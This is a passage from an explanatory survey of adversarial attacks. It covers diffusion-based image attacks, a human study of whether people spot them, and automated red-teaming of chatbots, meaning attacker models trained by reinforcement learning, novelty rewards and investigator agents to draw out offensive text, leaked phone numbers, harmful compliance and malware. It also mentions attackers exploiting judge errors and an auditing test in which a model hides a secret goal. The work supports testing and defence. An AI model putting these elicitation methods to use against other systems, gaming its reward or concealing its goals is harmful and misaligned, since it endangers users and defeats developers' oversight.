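Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, treat this as a conflict between making a picture look like the original and making it fool models that the attacker cannot inspect. Optimizing a weighted sum of the two goals tends to wreck the picture, because that is an easy way to confuse a classifier. This is reward hacking, where a system scores well on the stated measure in a way that defeats its purpose. When the researchers gave more weight to similarity in a one-stage version of their attack, the pictures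 were more similar to the originals but fooled fewer models.

Their solution has two stages. They first adjust the generator until it reliably reproduces the given photograph, even if its latent code is disturbed. They then search within a limited distance of the original code for one that fools a classifier. They compared attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, searching with ResNet-50 and testing on nine other models. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares each picture with its original, and identical pictures score 1.

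| Attack | Average success against the other nine models | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| cAdv | 32.0% | 0.98 |
| Natural Color Fool | 41.9% | 0.83 |
| ACA | 59.5% | 0.61 |
| Two-stage attack on the latent code | 88.0% | 0.69 |
| Two-stage attack on the text prompt | 62.1% | 0.82 |

The two-stage attack on the latent code beat ACA on both measures, so good design can reduce the conflict. The conflict is still visible in the last two rows, which are versions of the same method. The version that stays closer to the original succeeds far less often.

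### What 346 people noticed

SSIM and Fréchet distances are formulas, and the claim that an edit is imperceptible is about people. Fazlija and colleagues tested it with their SCOOTER framework. They chose three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks:

- SemanticAdv, the early hue and saturation attack by Hosseini and Poovendran
- cAdv
- Natural Color Fool, which recolours each part of a scene using colours typical of such parts
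- DiffAttack, which alters a diffusion model's latent code while trying to preserve the picture's structure
- AdvPP, which balances the classifier's error against a learned model of acceptable changes to the original
- ACA, which searches for a damaging latent code among those that should give natural pictures.

The researchers recruited participants online and screened them for colour blindness, since most such attacks change colours. Participants also read a short explanation of how people edit pictures and had to pick out the edited picture in at least five of six practice pairs. In all, 346 people completed the study, between 50 and 74 for each attack.

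Each person rated 50 unmodified ImageNet photographs and 50 attacked ones, mixed with six attention checks, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Participants saw one picture at a time and might never see the original of an attacked picture. This gave 17,300 ratings for each kind of photograph.

To pass, an attack's images had to have an average rating within 0.2 points of the average for unmodified photographs. Fazlija and colleagues based this tolerance on how much the average for unmodified photographs varied between random groups of participants. Their test required positive evidence of similarity, because an ordinary significance test would have let an attack pass if too few people took part to reveal a difference.

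| Attack | Success against the classifier | Average rating, attacked | Average rating, unmodified | Gap | Attacked pictures that GPT-4o flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 29.5% |
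| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 61.4% |

None of the six generators passed. Failing the test doesn't by itself prove that people can see a difference, but the smallest gap was more than five times the tolerance. Natural Color Fool often spread strong colour over the whole picture, and cAdv left distinct patches of it. DiffAttack tended to make textures too smooth or garble any text in the image.

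AdvPP came closest to passing as genuine. It mostly sharpened edges and distorted backgrounds, and its pictures also made people less sure about the unmodified ones, lowering their average rating to 0.59. Participants took longer too, about 23 minutes compared with 18 or 19 in the first four experiments. But AdvPP fooled the classifier on only 8.1% of the photographs, roughly 240 of 2,966, and people rated only those successes, which may well be the photographs that needed only a slight change. Among the six attacks, those that fooled the classifier more often also tended to be easier to spot, as one would expect from the conflict between the two goals, but six attacks are too few to establish a pattern.

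The result for cAdv looks very different from the one Bhattad and colleagues reported, but the two studies set different tasks. Bhattad and colleagues gave workers three seconds to compare two pictures. The SCOOTER participants had no time limit and had just practised spotting edits, so they were probably more alert than someone glancing at a photograph online.

The targets differed too. Bhattad and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, while Fazlija and colleagues attacked a classifier adversarially trained against small changes, which may have forced the attacks to make more obvious edits. Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge this, and that the original papers may have shown only their best-looking pictures. Their study therefore doesn't prove that people would notice the same attacks against an ordinary classifier. It does show that anyone who claims an attack is imperceptible has to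 specify which classifier it was used against and how carefully people looked.

### Cheaper judges

Paying participants for a study of one attack costs about £215. Fazlija and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to rate the same kinds of picture on the same scale, for at most about $5 per attack. It rated 95.8% of the unmodified photographs positively and about 90% of the pictures from four of the attacks negatively. It rated fewer than a third of the AdvPP pictures negatively, and its average rating for them was +0.50, compared with −0.52 from people.

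If GPT-4o flags most of an attack's pictures, people will probably notice the edits too, so researchers needn't pay people to judge them. If it labels the pictures genuine, researchers still need to ask people, because GPT-4o did worst on the most convincing attack. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

The usual formulas for measuring realism did worse. By one Fréchet distance, Natural Color Fool was easily the most realistic attack and AdvPP the least, the reverse of how people rated them. This may be partly an artefact, because such distances tend to be higher when computed from fewer pictures, and AdvPP had by far the fewest. Formulas that compare each picture with its original don't have this problem, but they also matched people's ratings poorly. Fazlija and colleagues tried fifteen, and even the most consistent one rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with those ratings.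 For cAdv, AdvPP and ACA, the correlation was close to zero.

SSIM scores can vary between studies and conflict with human judgment. Jiang and colleagues measured 0.98 for cAdv, the best score of any attack in their comparison, but Huang and Tang measured 0.71 for the same attack, and people rated its pictures as almost certainly edited. Huang and Tang's evidence that ScoreAdv looks natural consists of SSIM, a Fréchet distance and two other formulas. ScoreAdv was not among the six attacks that people judged. It may look better than those six, but its scores are weak evidence for that.

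### A visible edit can still be an error

A classifier that mislabels a recognisable object is still wrong even if the picture looks edited, so Natural Color Fool's results are striking. Its recolouring had a 92.2% success rate against a classifier trained to resist small pixel changes. Recolouring usually leaves shapes intact, so people can probably still name most of the objects. A mislabelled picture that looks edited but shows a recognisable object is an unrestricted adversarial example under Song and colleagues' definition, but not under the SCOOTER one.

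An obvious edit still works if the viewers don't mind it, as with the pirated boxing streams that Gilmer and colleagues described. The SCOOTER results are therefore reassuring only where an attacker must also deceive a person, such as a human moderator.

There is less evidence that people can name the objects than that they notice the edits. Fazlija and colleagues asked people how modified each picture looked, not what it showed. They describe many of ACA's pictures as new images that only vaguely resemble the original, with the main object drawn abstractly, so some of ACA's successes may not be classifier errors. The study left out pictures made from scratch. For those, the closest comparison is still the human tests by Song and colleagues, which used a much older generator and simpler subjects.

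## How can one language model find another's failures by asking it questions?

Nearly all the image attacks described so far rely on gradients from the target model or a substitute. Someone testing a commercial chatbot usually has only black-box access, so they can't get its gradients.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what else a tester who can only ask questions loses. Without gradients, the tester can't calculate which change to an input would bring the target closer to failing. Tracing a bad answer to the mechanism that produced it requires the network's internal signals, and retraining a copy to check for harmful abilities that the model doesn't normally show requires its weights. If the developer also hides the probability of each word, the tester can't tell how close a polite reply came to being a rude one.

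The tester can write an input x, read the output y and score it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that such tests don't depend on how the system works inside, and that their results accurately reflect how it behaves in practice.

### Readable and unreadable attacks

With white-box access, gradients work on text too, but less directly than on images, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used the gradient to estimate how much the loss would change if they swapped one token (a word or piece of a word) for any other in the vocabulary. They kept the most promising swaps and repeated the process. This produced a short phrase that caused errors when placed in front of almost any input. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" before positive film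 reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A nonsense phrase of six tokens made GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produce explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples.

The search produces nonsense because it scores a phrase only by its effect on the target, not its grammar. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a later project based on this work, also attributes the nonsense to the method's separate updates to each token.

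The GPT-2 result shows a developer that the model can produce racist text and that one odd string triggers it. Hardly any user would type that string, and it gives little idea of what else might have the same effect. A readable question is more useful. If "What is your most embarrassing moment?" gets a vulgar answer, real users will probably run into the problem, and the developer can try similar questions to see how widespread it is.

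Unreadable attacks can still be informative, and gradient search sometimes finds real words. Wallace and colleagues also attacked models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the word "nobody" to the second sentence made one model answer "contradiction" for 99.43% of the pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first. In the training data, "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with that answer, so the attack exposed a shortcut the model had learned. An attacker has no reason to care whether an input is readable, so a developer who tests only fluent questions may miss attacks that would work.

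### Attacker, target and judge

In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of its release, after users provoked it into posting racist and sexual messages. To find such failures before the public did, developers mostly paid people to look for them, which is slow and expensive. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks that 324 people made on chatbots built by Anthropic, an AI company. Most of these people earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations. At that rate, all the attacks would have cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000 in wages.

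Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, automated the search in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Their method repeats three steps:

1. An attacker model generates a question x.
2. The target model generates a reply y.
3. A judge computes r(x, y), a score for how likely the reply is to be harmful.

The judge can be a trained classifier or a few lines of code, such as a program that searches for anything in the format of a US Social Security number. Perez and colleagues required only that the target answer questions and the judge return a score. DeepMind had full access to its own chatbot, but a method that worked without that access would work with many other targets and judges.

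The target in the experiments was a chatbot based on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. Gopher had learned to continue text from the internet, so a hand-written introduction was placed before every conversation to make it reply like a polite assistant. The attacker was also Gopher, with different instructions. The main judge was a much smaller version of Gopher, trained on conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke other chatbots. It agreed with human labels on 84.5% of messages in those conversations.

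Researchers still use this basic design. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and Tatli, 2026) and *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both train an attacker model against a chosen target. In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent rewrites the attack program itself.

### Four ways to generate questions

The simplest method, zero-shot prompting, gives the attacker model an instruction but no examples. Perez and colleagues gave Gopher the heading "List of questions to ask someone:" followed by "1.", and it continued with a plausible first question. They sampled each token at random from the most likely candidates, so repeated runs gave different questions. They discarded everything after the first question mark and stopped once they had 500,000 different questions.

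Most of the questions were ordinary small talk about work, family or hobbies, and the judge rated only 2.3% of them offensive. But it flagged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies, a total of 18,444 failures. No one wrote the questions by hand or told the attacker model to be provocative.

The second method, which the paper calls stochastic few-shot generation, puts five earlier questions into the list and has the model continue it. The program picks those five at random, but favours questions that drew offensive replies. The chance of picking a question is proportional to

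exp(r(x, y) / T),

where T was 0.1 in the main experiment. A question whose reply scored 0.9 is then e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely to appear as one whose reply scored 0.1. Lowering T strengthens the preference. The new questions resemble those in the list, and the share of offensive replies rose to 7.7%.

Supervised fine-tuning instead changes the attacker model's weights. Perez and colleagues trained Gopher on 90% of the questions that had caused failures, to make it generate similar ones more often. They went through the data only once, because further training might have led the model to repeat those questions. The resulting model's questions drew offensive replies 8.7% of the time.

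All three methods depend on failures that ordinary prompting happens to find, or on questions much like them. Reinforcement learning lets the attacker model move further away. It generates a question, receives a reward based on the judge's score for the reply, and adjusts its weights so that highly rewarded questions become more likely. With θ for the attacker's weights, the aim is to

maximise over θ: the average of R(x, y), for questions x from the attacker and replies y from the target.

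The attacker's reward was R = −log(1 − r), where r is the judge's estimate of the probability that the reply is offensive. A score of 0.5 gives a reward of about 0.7, and a score of 0.99 gives 4.6, so the attacker gains most from replies that the judge is nearly certain are offensive. A penalty of −3 for text without a question mark kept the attacker generating questions. Training started from the fine-tuned attacker, which already elicited some failures to learn from.

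### Learning without the target's gradients

Song and colleagues had to run their gradient calculation backwards through the classifier under attack, but reinforcement learning doesn't need to look inside the target. The weights it adjusts belong to the attacker model, and the tester has those. If p_θ(x) is the probability that the attacker generates question x, then

gradient of the average reward = the average of [ R(x, y) × gradient of log p_θ(x) ].

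This follows from the rule of calculus that the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p. The gradient of log p involves only the attacker. The target and the judge contribute a single number, R. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that this is why the method suits functions whose inner workings are unknown.

Suppose the attacker has two questions, and that A gets an offensive reply 40% of the time while B gets one 2% of the time. The attacker asks A with probability p and B otherwise. The reward R is 1 for an offensive reply and 0 for any other, so the average reward is 0.4p + 0.02(1 − p), which increases with p with slope 0.38.

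The tester doesn't know the 40% or the 2%, but can estimate the slope by asking. If p is now one half, the gradient of log probability is +2 for A and −2 for B. Each offensive reply to A therefore counts as +2, each offensive reply to B as −2, and everything else as 0. Over many questions the average is

½ × 0.4 × 2 − ½ × 0.02 × 2 = 0.38,

which is the right answer. The attacker should ask A more often, and nobody had to find out why A works.

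The disadvantage is noise. Ten questions might get no offensive replies, or only one to B, which would push the attacker the wrong way. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) says that reducing this noise is important for good performance. A common method is to subtract a baseline from the reward, which leaves the average slope unchanged. Perez and colleagues added a component to the attacker that predicted the reward, so that a question became more likely if its reward was higher than predicted and less likely if it was lower.

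### The penalty for drifting

If an attacker model is trained only to maximise reward and one question earns more than any other, its best strategy is to ask only that question. A model that did this would be nearly useless for testing. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that this would happen even if the search were perfect and the reward measured exactly what people wanted, because the objective gives no credit for variety.

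The usual remedy is to penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, here the fine-tuned attacker p₀. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the drift. It is the average, over questions from the new attacker, of log(p_θ(x) / p₀(x)). A question that the attacker now asks 100 times as often as before adds log 100, or 4.6, whenever it comes up. The objective becomes

average reward − β × KL divergence,

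where β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues derive the best possible attacker for this objective:

p*(x) = p₀(x) × exp(R(x) / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The attacker keeps its original mixture of questions, but multiplies the probability of each by a factor that depends on its reward. A large β keeps the mixture nearly unchanged, and a small one concentrates it on a few questions.

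Perez and colleagues set the strength with a number α, weighting the KL penalty by α and the reward part of the loss by 1 − α. This corresponds roughly to β = α / (1 − α). If a question's replies always score 0.99, then under the formula, training at α = 0.4 would multiply its probability relative to that of a question with zero reward by 1,000. At α = 0.3, the factor is about 46,000. These figures are only a rough guide, because the actual training also rescaled its rewards and may not have reached the optimum, but they suggest why small changes in α had such large effects.

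### Difficulty against variety

A good set of test questions should be difficult enough to cause many failures and varied enough to reveal different ones. The paper compares 2,598 questions from each method with the same number of opening questions written by the paid workers. Its measures of variety include the share of three-word sequences that are unique and Self-BLEU, which scores how closely a question's wording matches others in the set. A higher Self-BLEU score means more repetition.

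| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Stochastic few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
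| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid workers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

The automatic methods that produced more difficult questions also produced less varied ones. At the weakest penalty, more than 40% of replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker mostly asked variations of "If you were invisible, what would you do?", to which the chatbot might answer that it would spy on people. Such an attacker gives a developer thousands of failures that are nearly all the same.

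Some flagged replies may not be very serious. In one published example, the chatbot chose invisibility as a superpower so that it could "get away with all sorts of stuff". The judge flagged 46.3% of the replies to the zero-shot questions that mentioned invisibility. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the judge scores highly, so the 42.3% figure measures success against this judge, whose mistakes are a separate problem.

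The repetitive attacker is still useful because it imitates a malicious user, who will probably repeat any question that works. Zero-shot questions better represent what a broad range of people might ask. Perez and colleagues therefore recommend a mixture of methods.

### Compared with people

Perez and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning at α = 0.4 produced questions about as difficult and as varied as those the workers wrote. This is fair on Self-BLEU, but a noticeably larger share of the workers' three-word sequences were unique (69.1% against 60.5%). The workers' questions were also harder than the stochastic few-shot ones and, by the same measure, more varied. The comparison slightly disadvantages the workers, who had been trying to provoke other chatbots.

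The workers' questions were also much more offensive. Over a third were offensive, and such questions are more likely to get offensive replies. Among the harmless questions, the chatbot replied offensively to about 4.8% of those from the workers and about 10% of those generated by reinforcement learning. (The paper gives the second figure for α = 0.3, but its numbers are consistent only with α = 0.4.) Offensive replies to harmless questions matter more because users can get them without provoking the chatbot.

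A smaller attacker model, a version of Gopher with 7 billion weights, did surprisingly well. With stochastic few-shot generation at a very low T, its questions drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time and were more varied than the workers' on all four of the paper's measures. But 36.1% of its questions were offensive, so they may have succeeded partly because they were as rude as the workers'.

People and models also found different things. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases that most often signalled an offensive reply from the chatbot, and 37 of them never appeared in the workers' conversations. People can miss whole types of attack. Ganguli and colleagues found no requests for harmful computer code in their collection, although their models could write code. The workers' attacks did not include asking a model to play a malevolent character either, although the researchers' own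 staff had found that this worked well.

### From failures to causes

Because the questions were readable, Perez and colleagues could sort them by topic, using a program to divide the 18,444 zero-shot failures into 100 groups of similar questions. The questions in one group asked what the chatbot would do if it could act without consequences, and the chatbot went along with the premise instead of rejecting it. Questions in other groups asked about embarrassing moments or favourite swear words, and the chatbot gave vulgar answers.

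For some groups of failures, the developer could add an example to the chatbot's introduction in which it declines to accept a bad premise. The chatbot also kept telling a joke about dyslexic people that occurred 546 times in its training data, so the developer could remove the joke from that data before training the next model. The paper didn't test whether such repairs make a model reliable.

### Other kinds of harm

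Changing the prompt or the judge lets the same loop test for other failures. Perez and colleagues first reused the 500,000 zero-shot questions to look for leaked training data, counting any reply that shared 13 consecutive words with a training document. They found 1,709 such replies, including one in which the chatbot gave a blogger's favourite books as its own. Of these, 106 are of little concern because the question had asked for a quotation. More worryingly, the copied words in 821 replies occurred only once in the training data, so a text can leak without being widely repeated.

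To test for contact details, the researchers changed the heading so that it introduced a list of questions asking for a person's phone number, and generated 100,000 questions. They used a pattern that recognises phone numbers to search the chatbot's replies, and found one in 3,206 of them. Of the 2,790 different numbers, 479 were in the training data, including around 200 helplines and some real mobile numbers. The chatbot sometimes gave a hospital's number as its own, which could send unwanted calls to a busy service. Similar tests produced 749 email addresses from the training data and one Social Security number that may have been real. The only home address it gave was evidently made up.

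Bias is harder to test, because no single reply shows that a chatbot treats one group worse than another. Perez and colleagues had the attacker model generate names of groups and question templates with a gap for the name. They then put many groups into the same questions and compared how often the replies were offensive. The chatbot was most favourable about groups such as Jains and Sufi Muslims and often offensive about white men. The researchers suspect that its introduction, which told it how to behave, caused this.

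Many earlier studies tested only groups that the researchers expected to face bias, so they might have missed this result. The automatically generated list also included gnomes and people who like brunch. Perez and colleagues recommend using it only to suggest possible biases for people to review.

Finally, Perez and colleagues let the two models talk for up to 16 turns, generating 4,000 conversations with each of several methods. With every adversarial method, offensive replies tended to become more common as the conversation went on. The more offensive replies the chatbot had given in a row, the more likely the next was to be offensive. They conclude that a system should end offensive conversations early. That is sensible, but the pattern doesn't prove that one offensive reply causes the next, because some conversations may have started on a more provocative subject and stayed there.

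### What finding no failure means

The percentages describe a chatbot from 2022 whose good behaviour depended on an introduction, so they are weak evidence about current systems. The method also has more general limits. Perez and colleagues point out that an attacker model inherits biases from its training data and asks about some subjects and groups far more often than others. They generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly to reach the neglected subjects and groups. They also advise developers to examine small clusters of failures as well as large ones, because a failure that is rare in the test may be common in use.

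The researchers expect using the same model as attacker and target to help, because the attacker may ask about things that the target has memorised. In one case, the attacker asked for a particular organisation's email address, and the chatbot supplied it. But if Gopher rarely brings up a subject when writing questions, that subject will remain untested, even if Gopher handles it badly when replying.

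The judge has biases too. In its training conversations, the human worker always spoke first and was trying to be provocative, so the judge learned to associate opening messages with offence. At first it flagged 3.5 times as many of the attacker's questions as of the chatbot's replies. Perez and colleagues corrected this by placing "Hello" before each question when the judge scored it, so that the question was no longer the opening message. They noticed the bias because the totals looked odd. If a judge consistently missed some kind of harm, the bias would be harder to notice, because those failures would never appear in the results.

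Perez and colleagues treat a test that finds no failures as evidence of low risk only for the kinds of input tested. If the judge had found no failures across 500,000 independent questions, and had missed none, the tester could be about 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that fewer than 6 in a million questions from that attacker model, with that prompt, would cause a failure.

The failure rate on an attacker model's questions doesn't limit the failure rate on other inputs. If a chatbot insulted everyone who wrote to it in Welsh, an attacker model that generated only English questions could run for years without triggering the insults. Someone trying to make the chatbot fail can try Welsh, gibberish or a long conversation, and needs only one of them to work.

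## What do attacker models built since then do better?

The attacker models that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 tended to repeat themselves. Each optimized for one judge's scores, and most generated only one question per conversation. Researchers have since worked on each of these weaknesses, with uneven success.

### Rewarding questions that are new

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, blamed the repetition on a reward that gives no credit for new questions. A stronger KL penalty adds variety only by holding the attacker close to a starting model that may be bad at finding failures. The researchers therefore added three terms to the reward:

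R(y) − β · KL − λ₀ · log π(x) + λ₁ · B₁(x) + λ₂ · B₂(x).

R(y) is the judge's score for the reply, KL is the familiar penalty, and π(x) is the probability that the attacker generates question x. The added terms work as follows:

- **−log π(x)**, an entropy bonus, is larger for questions that the attacker was unlikely to generate, which keeps its choices random.
- **B₁(x)** is minus the overlap in wording between x and the attacker's earlier questions, measured by Self-BLEU.
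- **B₂(x)** is minus the total similarity in meaning between x and those questions. A separate model turns each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the similarity of two questions is the cosine of the angle between their lists.

B₁ and B₂ need a record of everything the attacker has generated, and this record seems to matter more than randomness. In one test, the attacker added a few words to film reviews and GPT-2 continued them. The entropy bonus alone did not make the wording more varied. Sampling more randomly did, but much less than the full method. The full method drew about as many toxic replies as plain reinforcement learning, and its test cases were far more varied. It also drew more toxic replies than the methods of Perez and colleagues against GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B, two models trained to follow instructions.

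The hardest target was LLaMA2-7b-chat, which its developers had trained to avoid toxic replies. It had produced none on a standard set of prompts, but an attacker about a fiftieth of its size found 196 prompts that drew replies a toxicity classifier rated as toxic. Several of the published examples are doubtful, however. The classifier gave a 94% probability of toxicity to a reply telling the user that they could not become a doctor because they were a language model, and 51% to a claim that college football is not a real activity. These replies are absurd but hardly toxic, so the attacker may have found errors in the classifier as well as in the target.

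Attackers rewarded only for success still produce less varied attacks as they train. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one for 24 rounds, with 16 attacks on each of 96 harmful requests per round. Diversity, measured as the average distance in meaning between attacks on the same request, fell to 52% of the untrained attacker's level when the target never changed. Retraining the target on successful attacks every second round delayed the fall, but diversity still ended at 55%. By the last few rounds of both runs, at least 80% of the attacks began with the same four words.

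Tava traces this to the reward. Successful attacks were more alike than the full set from the first round, and attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 14 percentage points more often than others. Each condition had only one run, so the exact figures are uncertain. The problem remained in these runs, but none included a novelty bonus, so they don't show whether one would fix it.

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, measured the trade-off between success and variety directly. They left the attacker model unchanged and trained a small network to choose its instructions from about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 tactics that people had posted online. One setting controls how readily the network tries unfamiliar combinations. These are the results of 10,000 attempts against Llama-3-70B:

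| How the instructions were chosen | Successful attacks | Different requests among them | Average similarity of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 876 | 864 | 0.262 |
| By the network, favouring exploration | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| By the network, favouring known successes | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.352 |

The exploring network found nearly twice as many successes as random choice, with almost no loss of variety. Favouring known successes tripled that number, but the attacks became more alike and covered fewer requests. Much of the variety comes from texts people had already written, so the method is better suited to covering known kinds of attack than to inventing new ones. Developers still want both success and variety. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an automated attacker for testing OpenAI's models, lists avoiding a single style of attack among its goals.

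### Starting from the answer

A developer may want to know whether any prompt would make a model fail in a particular way, such as by threatening a user or endorsing a certain myth. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained attackers, which they call investigators, to take a wanted output and generate prompts likely to produce it. The main target was Llama-3.1 8B, and the investigator started as a copy of it.

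Finding the reply to a prompt is easy, since the tester only has to run the target. Working backwards from a reply to a prompt is much harder. The method does it in three stages:

1. **A reverse model.** The researchers take prompts from an existing collection and record the target's reply to each. They then train the investigator to predict the prompt from the reply. It learns to write prompts on the right subject, but they seldom produce exactly the output wanted.
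2. **Preference training.** The investigator generates several prompts for one wanted output, and the researchers compare them in pairs. The better prompt is the one for which the target gives that output the higher probability, p(y | x). Training then makes the better prompts more likely and the worse ones less likely.
3. **The Frank-Wolfe step.** Preference training tends to settle on one strategy, often a plain request to repeat the wanted text. The researchers therefore train another investigator with a penalty for prompts that the earlier ones would have generated, and repeat this several times.

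The reward in the Frank-Wolfe step is

log p(y | x) − λ · log q(x | y),

where q is the average of the earlier investigators. Suppose that λ is 0.5, as it was in one of the experiments, and that the earlier investigators were 100 times as likely to write prompt A as prompt B. Prompt A must then make the wanted output 10 times as likely as B does to earn the same reward. At the end, the researchers pool all the investigators. The name comes from a 1956 optimisation method whose steps have the same form.

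Li and colleagues tested this on 574 harmful sentences that the target had to reproduce exactly, and on 50 harmful requests that it should have refused. The investigator wrote 25 prompts for each, and only the best one counted. Higher entropy means the prompts are more varied.

| Investigator | Success on sentences | Entropy | Success on requests | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse model only | 2.6% | 0.354 | 42% | 0.333 |
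| After preference training | 98.8% | 0.107 | 98% | 0.299 |
| Pooled after Frank-Wolfe | 97.7% | 3.416 | 98% | 2.079 |

Preference training accounted for nearly all the success on the sentences and more than half of it on the requests, where the reverse model alone reached 42%. Elsewhere the paper reports 100% for preference training on the requests. Frank-Wolfe then made the attacks more varied with almost no loss of success. An earlier gradient search scored 56% on such requests, but it was tested against Llama 2 and on different data, so the results are only roughly comparable.

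The result on exact sentences is weaker than it looks because, in all the published examples, the prompt already contains the harmful sentence and tells the target to copy it. Rando and colleagues call this kind of attack trivial. The Frank-Wolfe investigators mostly found new wordings of that instruction, so some of the extra entropy comes from differences in phrasing. The strategies differed more when the goal was to elicit ordinary web text. One investigator began with a table of facts, and another wrote a passage that led naturally into the text.

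The investigators' prompts also worked on some models that weren't used to train the investigators. On the 50 requests, they succeeded 98% of the time against Llama-3.3 70B, 28% at best against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reverse model was trained on real chatbot conversations, which may include attacks that people invented. When it was trained on synthetic conversations instead, the best rate against GPT-4o was 8% and the rate against Claude was zero. Much of the transfer to those two models may therefore have come from attacks that people invented.

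The attacker can also describe the wanted output instead of writing it out. One model then infers a reply that fits the description, and another infers a prompt for that reply. In a test with 3,600 common misconceptions as goals, at least one of 25 prompts made the target endorse the misconception in 85.2% of cases. The reverse models alone reached 81.7%, so the later stages added little here. The same Llama model served as both target and judge, and in one of the published successes the target continues what reads like a vampire story.

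### Goals that the attacker has not practised

An attacker trained with a judge may produce little else but profanity if that is the easiest way to score, even though the judge could recognise other harms. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, set out to build an attacker that accepts any goal described in plain language.

The attacker, Qwen3-8B, was trained on 15 goals, most of them kinds of offensive text such as insults, threats and slurs. For each goal, a large language model wrote specific examples, ways of disguising a request, and five yes-or-no questions for judging the reply. Combining the examples and disguises gave 36,220 training instructions. The attacker wrote an attack for each instruction, the target replied, and a judge model answered the five questions. The reward was 1 for a success, 0 for a failure, and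 −0.2 for an answer in the wrong format.

The researchers held back six other goals for testing: malware, code that exploits a weakness in web templates, hidden control codes for a computer terminal, and programs in three languages that use software packages that don't exist. The baseline was the same Qwen3-8B without the extra training, given equally detailed instructions. The test targets were Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12b.

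| Goals | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The 15 used in training | 33.89% | 85% |
| The six held back | 20.87% | 29.35% |

The trained attacker's advantage was about 51 percentage points on familiar goals but only 8 on new ones. The first gap may overstate its advantage, because a larger model judged those attacks with the same questions that had guided the training. For the new goals, the researchers used separate programs that look for telltale patterns in a reply. Another version, trained against a different target, scored 37.8% on the new goals, although the researchers had ranked it lower on the familiar ones. Results on familiar goals therefore don't reliably predict which attacker will do best on new ones.

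Those pattern-matching programs make mistakes too. The one for malware only checks whether the reply contains code, since no simple program can tell whether code is harmful. In an earlier experiment with malware as the only goal, the attacker learned to ask for a vaguely described security script, which often produced harmless code that still earned full marks. Padmakumar and colleagues found no significant cases of this after training on many goals with written judging questions. They suggest that the variety of instructions and questions made such shortcuts harder to learn.

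The trained attackers still repeated themselves. On average, their successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's. A reward for variety improved both variety and success on new goals in one run, but made training collapse in another.

### Agents that hold whole conversations

Some failures don't show up in a single reply. A model may become steadily more excitable over a conversation, or treat one group of users differently from everyone else. To notice this, a tester has to form a hypothesis, test it and adjust. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes three agents that do this. The researchers tested them on models in which they had planted a problem, so they knew what the agents should find.

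The first agent investigates freely. It can talk to the target, search the target's training data, and use tools that read the network's internal signals. In a test, it had to discover a goal that the target had learned to keep secret. It succeeded in only 13% of runs, and one of its main weaknesses was sticking to an early idea. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Three of four human teams had solved the same task. Anthropic found that the data search and the internal tools were essential, and a tester with only black-box access would have neither. The researchers had also used this task while developing the agent, so the score may be too high.

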